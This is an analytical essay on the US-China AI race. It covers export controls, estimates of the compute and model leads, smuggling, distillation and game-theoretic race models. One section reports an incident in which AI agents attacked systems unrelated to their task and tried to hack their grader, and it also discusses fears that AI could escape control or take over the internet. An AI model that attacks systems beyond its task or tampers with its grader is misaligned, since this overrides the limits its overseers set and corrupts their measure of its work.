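The third danger is to American democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China, but they doubt that the United States would stay democratic. A race also requires speed and secrecy, which would leave voters and Congress little say in the system's purpose.

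Amodei shares the fear that AI could put great power in a few hands. His supporters could add that slowing down does not remove this danger, because a joint international project would also concentrate power. But the secrecy around AI development comes largely from the race.

Katzke and Futerman think governments can escape the race because they are in a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather both held back and races only if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. To illustrate the trust dilemma, they give each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. With those numbers, a country should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026),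 in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium.

The result depends on giving the lone racer only 2 points. A government that was confident of controlling its AI and valued dominance highly might put that figure above 10, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead despite the danger to everyone. An agreement would change that decision only if it were reliable enough to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

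Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the United States could try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. Their argument therefore counts against containment only if the United States also races, or if China cannot tell that it is not racing.

### Winning a race to something nobody can control

The best-known attack on the "entente" of democracies that Amodei proposed is *The Hopium Wars* (2024), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone reaches the finish, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

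Tegmark argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most alignment work up to that point had trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He expects that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners. The first AGI will then probably escape control, regardless of which country built it. His argument depends on this prediction about the state of the science, whereas Katzke and Futerman ask only what follows if superintelligence is decisive.

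Tegmark would hold AGI to the standards that regulators apply to other dangerous machines. A jet engine's chance of failing in an hour of use must be below 0.0001 per cent, and so must a reactor's chance of melting down in a year. Nobody can offer a comparable number for AGI. Until someone can, he wants countries to develop only "tool AI", controllable systems that do specific jobs such as driving cars or helping to discover drugs. He thinks each country would ban uncontrollable systems for its own sake, as each already bans unsafe medicines and aircraft, and that the United States and China would then press everyone else to do the same. He thinks good AGI will be worth the wait even if it takes another couple of decades.

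Noosphere89, a commenter on the post, replied that the argument depends on which disaster is more likely. He guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 5 to 25 per cent. Someone with those beliefs might reasonably accept some risk of losing control of AI to keep dictators from developing it first. Tegmark could answer that an uncontrollable system would not protect anyone from dictatorship.

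The tool AI proposal has also become harder to carry out since 2024. The most useful products are now general-purpose models that write software and work alone for hours. A rule that allowed only tools would have to separate tool functions from other functions in products that people already use.

Tegmark objects mainly to the part of the entente that calls for "scaling quickly". Someone could drop that part and keep the chip controls, which might even slow the overall race by leaving one racer with less compute. Mowshowitz takes roughly this position in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial attitude to China is unlikely to end well.

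### How defensive steps look from the other side

A security dilemma arises when one country takes steps to protect itself and another sees them as preparation for an attack. The second country arms in response, which seems to confirm the first country's fears, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who set out the theory in 1978, thought the problem was worst when attackers had the advantage and when nobody could tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

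AI may well meet both conditions. If a few months' lead could be decisive, moving first brings a large advantage. The same chips can train both medical and military models. AI is also harder to count than missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that because tests of AI systems are imprecise, the two sides may disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win.

American supporters of a chip ban see it as only refusing to help a rival. Anthropic wrote in its 2028 paper that the main task was to "avoid squandering our advantage". From Beijing's perspective, the United States is denying ordinary Chinese companies the means to grow, and American officials have said they want the largest possible lead. Amodei went further in his 2024 essay, hoping the democracies would achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.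 Katzke and Futerman think statements like these give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect of American controls and Chinese countermeasures, in which a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. The Cairo Review essay warns that the American approach could start a conflict and undo progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

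Supporters of the controls usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would gain nothing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that supporters often assume such claims and rarely examine them separately. Even if restrictions make China more determined, they also leave it with fewer chips, which may slow it down more than the added determination speeds it up. Critics have a good case that containment gives China a stronger motive to race, but they also need to show that this motive outweighs the lost compute.

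Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the premise that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of that story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the only real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. American lobbying against regulation suggests that some of the people who promote the story about China also profit from it.

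On this view, the fiction is dangerous because it could come true. If American leaders build superintelligence to beat China, Chinese leaders may decide they have to compete. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from a collection of essays that a Cambridge University project published in 2026. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that opened by saying the United States was in a race for global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is limited direct evidence, a single remark passed on by an American researcher who was there, but it describes the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh predicts.

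### What China is trying to build

Most of the evidence from official documents suggests that Beijing wants to use AI throughout the economy. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the fullest statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer, which collected this evidence in May 2026, adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would require.

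Translation may have added to the confusion. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something useful in many industries rather than a machine that outdoes people at everything. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks AGI would need a body to interact with the physical world.

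Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Transformer argues that these companies spend only a fraction of what American ones do, and contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which is a large investment but still far below American spending.

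The Chinese state also appears to see AI as more than another industrial technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Neither shows that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence, but it would have less reason to discourage them from travelling there if it wanted AI only for industrial uses.

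The writers who doubt that China is racing are a fairly small group. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who thought in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way, also wrote the October 2026 paper with Rendall. The writer of the *Transformer* article has written with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if they worked separately, although anyone can check the official documents they rely on. Rendall and his co-authors say only that China does not obviously seem to be racing "in public", and a secret programme would leave fewer traces in a five-year plan.

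The bigger difficulty is that China may be concentrating on adoption because it lacks the chips to do anything else. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. This is consistent both with the critics' view that China never wanted the race and with the supporters' view that export controls are keeping it out. The best test would be what Chinese developers and officials did if chips became plentiful.

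On the public evidence, Beijing was probably not running a national race to superintelligence in the spring of 2026, though several leading Chinese companies would like to build it. American policy could therefore still influence what Beijing does next. The evidence also weakens Tegmark's claim that a Western race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, since American companies had already been racing for years.

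### Uncontrollable AI and a decisive lead

The charge of contradiction came in September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

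In the same essay he argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, China would pull ahead and might dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

In the newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei's essay is inconsistent because it warns that AI may escape human control when it discusses safety, but treats the same systems as obedient weapons in the hands of familiar governments when it discusses China. Bauschard also asks why American developers should expect to control a technology powerful enough to make factories, energy, alliances and armies count for so little. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look like "a closing window" to China.

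This objection does not show that Amodei is inconsistent. He expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI, and says that even if they keep control, they could use the AI to dominate others. He claims that building advanced AI too fast is dangerous, not that it can never be controlled, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He can consistently want a lead to gain that time.

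The size of the lead is a harder problem for Amodei. If he wants a year or two and will slow down only by as much as the lead, he is at least three months short on Chhabra's July estimate, and perhaps eighteen. He could make up the difference with tighter controls, if they worked in time, or with an agreement under which China slowed down too. The third step of his plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described his June essay as treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies walled off from autocracies, so the third step gives Beijing a larger part in his plans.

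Amodei's limit also makes the amount of caution depend on China's speed rather than on the state of the science. If the lead ran out while American systems were still unsafe, developers would have to carry on anyway. Amodei defends this by arguing that a Chinese system would be worse because its builders would take less care. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, replies that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Shultz also rejects Amodei's description of American companies as "carefully preventing" such risks. Amodei's own essay supports this objection, since he writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

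China would also have little reason to find the slowdown in this plan reassuring. If American companies resume full speed as soon as China is about to draw level, holding back never gives China the chance to catch up.

"Lead, then slow down" also works only if the government wants to slow down. Rendall and colleagues make this point against Aschenbrenner, who assumed that Washington would care about safety once it was ahead. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. Some supporters of American leadership oppose any slowdown. Leavy (2026), for example, is titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

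The plan is consistent, but it would protect people only if the lead lasted longer than the safety work. Nobody knows how long that work will take. Tegmark, who saw no credible method of control in 2024, would consider even a two-year lead a gamble.

### What both camps accept, and where they part

Tegmark has described a growing split among people who work on AI safety, in which one camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants to race to it safely. Both camps still think that AI could soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, that nobody can yet guarantee control of it, and that a close race makes developers careless. Neither wants the Chinese Communist Party to dominate the world. Many critics of racing also accept that the United States cannot stop while China carries on. Bauschard says so, and in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to race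 should race too. Tegmark is more hopeful because he expects each country to ban uncontrollable AI in its own interest.

They disagree about these questions of fact:

- How long is the American lead, and how much of it comes from the restrictions?
- Would that be enough time to make very powerful systems safe?
- Do American companies and officials use the lead for safety, or to go faster?
- Are Chinese developers less careful than American ones, and does being behind make them more careless?
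- Would China pursue superintelligence whatever the United States did? If restrictions make it try harder, does that outweigh the chips it loses?
- Would Beijing accept being shut out, or take dangerous steps to prevent it?
- Does a large lead make China more willing to agree to limits, or less?

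## How large a lead the restrictions have produced

The United States leads China in both computing power and AI models. By most estimates, American developers have between five and twelve times as much computing power available as Chinese developers (the compute lead). Most recent estimates put the best American models three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones (the model lead). Export controls act on the compute lead, but only the model lead provides time for safety work.

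### The compute lead

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The estimate comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Working from the two companies' published plans, McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip by the number he expected the company to make. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would increase production by half each year. He used two cases for Huawei. The middle case, based on the high end of public estimates, had 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. The high case doubled those numbers and produced the estimate that Anthropic cited. In the middle case, Huawei would produce under 3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

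Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached much the same answer for 2026 by counting memory. Huawei can finish only as many chips as it has memory for, so Epoch added up its supplies: old stocks from Samsung, smuggled memory, a small amount of Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and a slower substitute that goes into about half the chips. That is enough for about 1.5 million chips, with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of the range. Epoch also estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, as in McGuire's high case.

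One year's output from one company is only part of a country's compute. Chips last for years, China has other chip designers, and its companies also import, smuggle and rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all of this in 2026, measuring it in H100-equivalents:

| Source of compute | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
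| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague separately estimated the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The world total was about 20 million. If American developers could use all the compute that China did not use, they would have about six times as much as China, or ten times as much if China could not rent compute. These ratios overstate the lead somewhat, because other countries use some of the remainder.

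*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the current ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Anthropic cites an unnamed study that gives an advantage of about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its restrictions. That figure is within the current range, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic expects tighter controls to add.

Other methods give very different ratios. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one, but a raw count ignores how much better the American chips are. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) looked only at chips made in 2026. It estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. The higher figure assumes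 that developers can use the newest chips' ability to calculate with very short, 4-bit numbers. If the gap in new supply is that large, the ratio between the two countries' total stocks should grow over time, provided the controls hold.

### The model lead

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing countries, but the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

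In the newest measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Much of the gap between open and closed models is therefore unrelated to nationality. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In October, Epoch put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

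A lag measured in days can correspond to a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in late October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the gap between open and closed models on its index from 12 points to 3, according to She Zongming's column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) on the Chinese site Phoenix. American companies then released stronger models. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

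Benchmarks may also make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests or accidentally train it on the questions, which is harder if the questions are private. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. The same doubt applied to Kimi K3, the July 2026 model that first brought Moonshot close to the frontier. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, on 30. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) argued that such results overstated how close K3 was. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called it a true frontier model and thought the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

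Chinese progress has also surprised people who follow it closely. In May 2026 Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out. His estimate could still be right, because a model can do well on general tests but be weaker at hacking, and Epoch's later estimate is at the lower end of his range.

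All these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released publicly, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the true gap is larger than measured. But even if the lead were twice Raschka's three months, it would only match the six-month safety delay that Amodei and Aschenbrenner used as an example.

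### What a compute ratio is worth in time

A simple formula converts a compute lead into a delay. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and the rival always has 1/*R* as much. The rival will reach the leader's present level after *T* years, when growth has made up for the ratio, so *g*^*T* = *R*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

If *R* is 11 and *g* is 4, the delay is 2.40 divided by 1.39, or about 1.7 years. A growth factor of 4 is realistic, since McGuire reports that the compute for a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At fourfold growth, each doubling of the compute ratio adds six months to the lead, so a 12-month lead needs a ratio of 4 and a 24-month lead a ratio of 16.

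By this calculation, the United States should already have a lead well within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months, but the measured lead is much shorter. Under the same formula, a lag of 93 days corresponds to a compute ratio of only 1.4.

Part of the explanation is that several companies split America's chips and use many of them to serve customers. A Chinese company can put a larger share of China's smaller stock into one training run. Asia Society concedes that Chinese developers have built competitive models with a fraction of American compute, but argues that they will find it much harder to serve a model to the whole world.

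The formula also leaves out improvements in algorithms. Suppose these cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, and Chinese developers learn of them at once from papers and open models. The factor *g* is then 12 instead of 4, and an 11-fold compute lead amounts to less than 12 months. Copying can shorten the delay further, because a follower avoids many of the leader's failed experiments.

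The formula omits some factors that would lengthen the delay. It assumes that both countries' compute grows at the same rate, but if China's grows more slowly, *R* increases and so does the delay. Compute will also matter more if AI systems do most of the research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees and says that a country with ten times the compute can employ roughly ten times as many. If those employees are AI researchers, a compute lead can produce better algorithms as well as larger models. Anthropic relies on this effect when it argues that the lead will compound. Anthropic may be right about the next few years, but the effect was not strong enough to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro more than three months behind on Raschka's measure.

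### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch collected cases of chips that had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers and adjusted for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how many chips each sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

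Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the known diversion. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment describes a front company that ordered far more machines than it could use and passed most of them to China through brokers, but it traces only about $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore rental company. It imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, including at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The missing ones would be worth about $1.7 billion. Nobody has shown that they are all in China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none are.

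The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumed that reporters and officials detect about a quarter of it, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is well within Epoch's range of estimates, but the two are not independent because both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security.

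Even so, smuggling is much larger than the tens of thousands of chips that Amodei had in mind in January 2025. Epoch's central estimate is that about 466,000 individual chips had been smuggled by the end of that year. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, stopping the trade from the start would have made the ratio of American to Chinese compute 50% larger, which under the formula adds about three and a half months to the American lead.

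### Rented chips in Southeast Asia

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres while renting them was still legal, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips amount to about a million H100-equivalents, making them the largest single source of Chinese compute, and also the least certain. The biggest unknown is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

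King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, added up the rentals that journalists had reported and got about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Her upper limit is nine million, which is all the compute available for rent worldwide minus what American AI companies use. She thinks the true figure is near the low end of this range. Even that much rented compute would have increased the compute available to China by more than 60 per cent.

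ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. That seems mistaken, since the chips need fast links to each other, not to the engineers in China. Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists three benefits of leaving this gap open: Washington can see some of what Chinese companies are doing, American cloud companies keep their customers, and the United States can cut off access later, which is easier with rented chips than with sold ones. But the option to cut off access produces no lead until Washington uses it. On ChinaTalk's figures, ending all rental would have raised the American ratio by more than half, adding about four months to the lead by the formula. The new rule will achieve less than that if companies spread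 their rentals over many small sites.

### Distillation

Distillation affects the model lead without changing the compute lead. It saves a Chinese company much of the work of producing good training data. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have created thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that spared companies from building their own data pipelines.

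That is good evidence that distillation happens, but it is much less clear how much it shortens the lead. Chhabra estimates that it halves the lead, though outsiders cannot check this estimate.

Events in the second half of 2026 provided a rough test of how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, American companies strengthened their defences, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop distillation. Chinese companies then released no flagship models for about two months, which many people took as a sign that they could not progress without copying. On 24 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7 on a demanding coding test, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. She Zongming calls this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

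It counts against the strongest version of that idea, but weaker versions could still be true. Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the defences improved, and K3.1 Pro builds on K3. Moonshot denies that it copied existing models. It credits K3's improvement to its own designs, including a new optimiser, which adjusts a model's weights during training, and ways for the model to relate different parts of a text with less computation. Those designs may well be original, but a company can train an original design on another model's answers, so their originality would not show where the training data came from. Lambert attributed K3 to Moonshot doing familiar things well, including data, algorithms and architecture.

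Anthropic also points out that distillation takes a fair amount of compute, so chip controls may limit how much distillation Chinese companies can do.

### The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, disagree with Washington's approach. They argue that the United States should sell China good chips, though not the best ones, so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American technology.

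Nvidia's strength is partly its software. Developers around the world, including those in China, have written programs for Nvidia's system, CUDA, and would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to use Huawei's chips. Epoch AI looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. A ban forces Chinese developers to switch and gives Huawei guaranteed customers, who will find the faults in its software and fund its next chips. Nvidia loses a market that once provided 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue. A ban also gives up a threat that Washington could have kept for a crisis or a negotiation, since a China that still depended on Nvidia would have more to lose from a later cut-off.

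Supporters of selling can point to signs that this is happening. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast, a trade publication. Forkast also cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese-made AI chips will rise from 17 per cent of the domestic market in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the restrictions may also have encouraged China to develop models that need less compute and that anyone can run. These models now compete with American ones worldwide. If Ding is right to doubt Anthropic's timing, the United States could end up without a lead or any leverage.

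The weak point in this argument is supply. Huawei's customers already want more chips than it can make, so giving it more customers does little to raise its output for now. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks Chinese factories could in principle make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year, but the dies also need memory. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Huawei also cannot get the machines needed to print finer circuits. Its main hope of getting around that problem is to stack processor layers, and its first chip built this way is due in 2030.

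Huawei can gain a large share of the Chinese market without coming close to Nvidia's output, because the market is short of chips. Forkast reports that Chinese production should exceed Chinese demand by 2028. This projection is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates unless it includes many weaker chips or assumes that Chinese companies want far less compute than American ones.

The evidence from Chinese executives also supports the controls. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. The quotation calls for some caution, because he has an interest in getting more chips and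 Anthropic chose it. But if he is right, selling chips would give China more compute without making it more dependent. China began its big chip programmes years before the controls, and Beijing has since discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips they were allowed to have.

The number of chips Washington sells matters as much as their quality. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow sales of up to about 890,000 chips, which would raise China's total processing power to over 250 per cent above its projected 2026 level. IFP estimated up to a million chips, or about four times what China could make itself that year, and Phillips-Robins and Tan thought it could be two million. If IAPS is right, full sales would divide the American compute ratio by three and a half. By the formula, that would shorten China's delay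 by about 11 months, more than stopping both smuggling and rental would add. Sales on that scale seemed unlikely by May, when Huang told investors to expect nothing from future approvals.

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a compromise in which the United States would sell China chips no better than those China can already make in quantity, and would limit the number to keep a compute lead of about eight or nine to one. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of American progress. This would preserve a lead better than selling chips 18 months behind the American frontier, because American chips improve much faster than Chinese ones. But officials would need to know China's total compute, which no one has measured to within a factor of two.

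### How much of the lead comes from the controls

The controls are only one reason the United States has more compute. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers were short of compute because of export controls and a lack of capital. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, compared with Alibaba's $53 billion over three years.

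AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives two figures that help separate these causes. It estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together, these differences mean that American companies' spending that year bought 6.4 times as much compute (1.6 × 4). The formula attributes about four months of delay to the higher price and a year to the lower spending.

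That probably understates the controls' effect, because companies also spend less when they cannot buy what they want. McGuire thinks the chip shortage is the main reason Chinese cloud companies invest only a seventh as much as American ones. Liang of DeepSeek also blamed the chip bans, but his company had a wealthy hedge fund behind it and was small by American standards. Chinese companies probably would not have matched $650 billion of American spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell to them, because they earn far less from AI and have less access to capital.

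Talent explains less of the US lead. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data, algorithms and electricity, and Anthropic also calls Chinese researchers world-class. Their skill helps explain why the US lead in models is so much smaller than its lead in compute.

The restrictions on chipmaking equipment have probably had the most lasting effect, because they keep Chinese factories from making enough good chips at any price. The controls on finished chips have had a smaller effect, after years of smuggling, chip rental and rule changes. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the controls have directly delayed China by about four months, or by up to 16 months if they also explain all of the difference in spending between the US and China. The measured lead of American models is closer to four months than to 16, and higher American spending would have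 produced some of it even without controls.

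## What formal models say about spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead has to decide how much of its lead to give up for safety, knowing that its rival will respond. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of that decision since 2013. The models help identify when a longer lead would make a race safer, but they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

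### The basic race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

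A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the follower must choose a level just below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by skipping precautions.
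2. If the follower overtakes, its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ, the chance that its own AI works.
3. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. So it overtakes only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

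To take invented numbers, under the formula a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If export controls raise the lead to 0.45 and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to 10 per cent. But if the controls also double enmity to 1, the risk rises to 55 per cent. A longer lead reduces the risk only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Here the lead grows by half, so the risk falls only if enmity stays below 0.75.

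In this calculation, *e* is the follower's enmity, or how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. It does not include American feelings about China. Credible promises to share AI's benefits and leave China alone would lower it, while talk of an "eternal 1991" would presumably raise it. The model caps enmity at 1, so if Beijing already considers an American victory almost as bad as a catastrophe, containment can hardly make it more hostile, and a longer lead is nearly pure gain. If Beijing is fairly relaxed about coming second, containment could do much more harm. The result therefore depends heavily on whether China was already racing, which is disputed.

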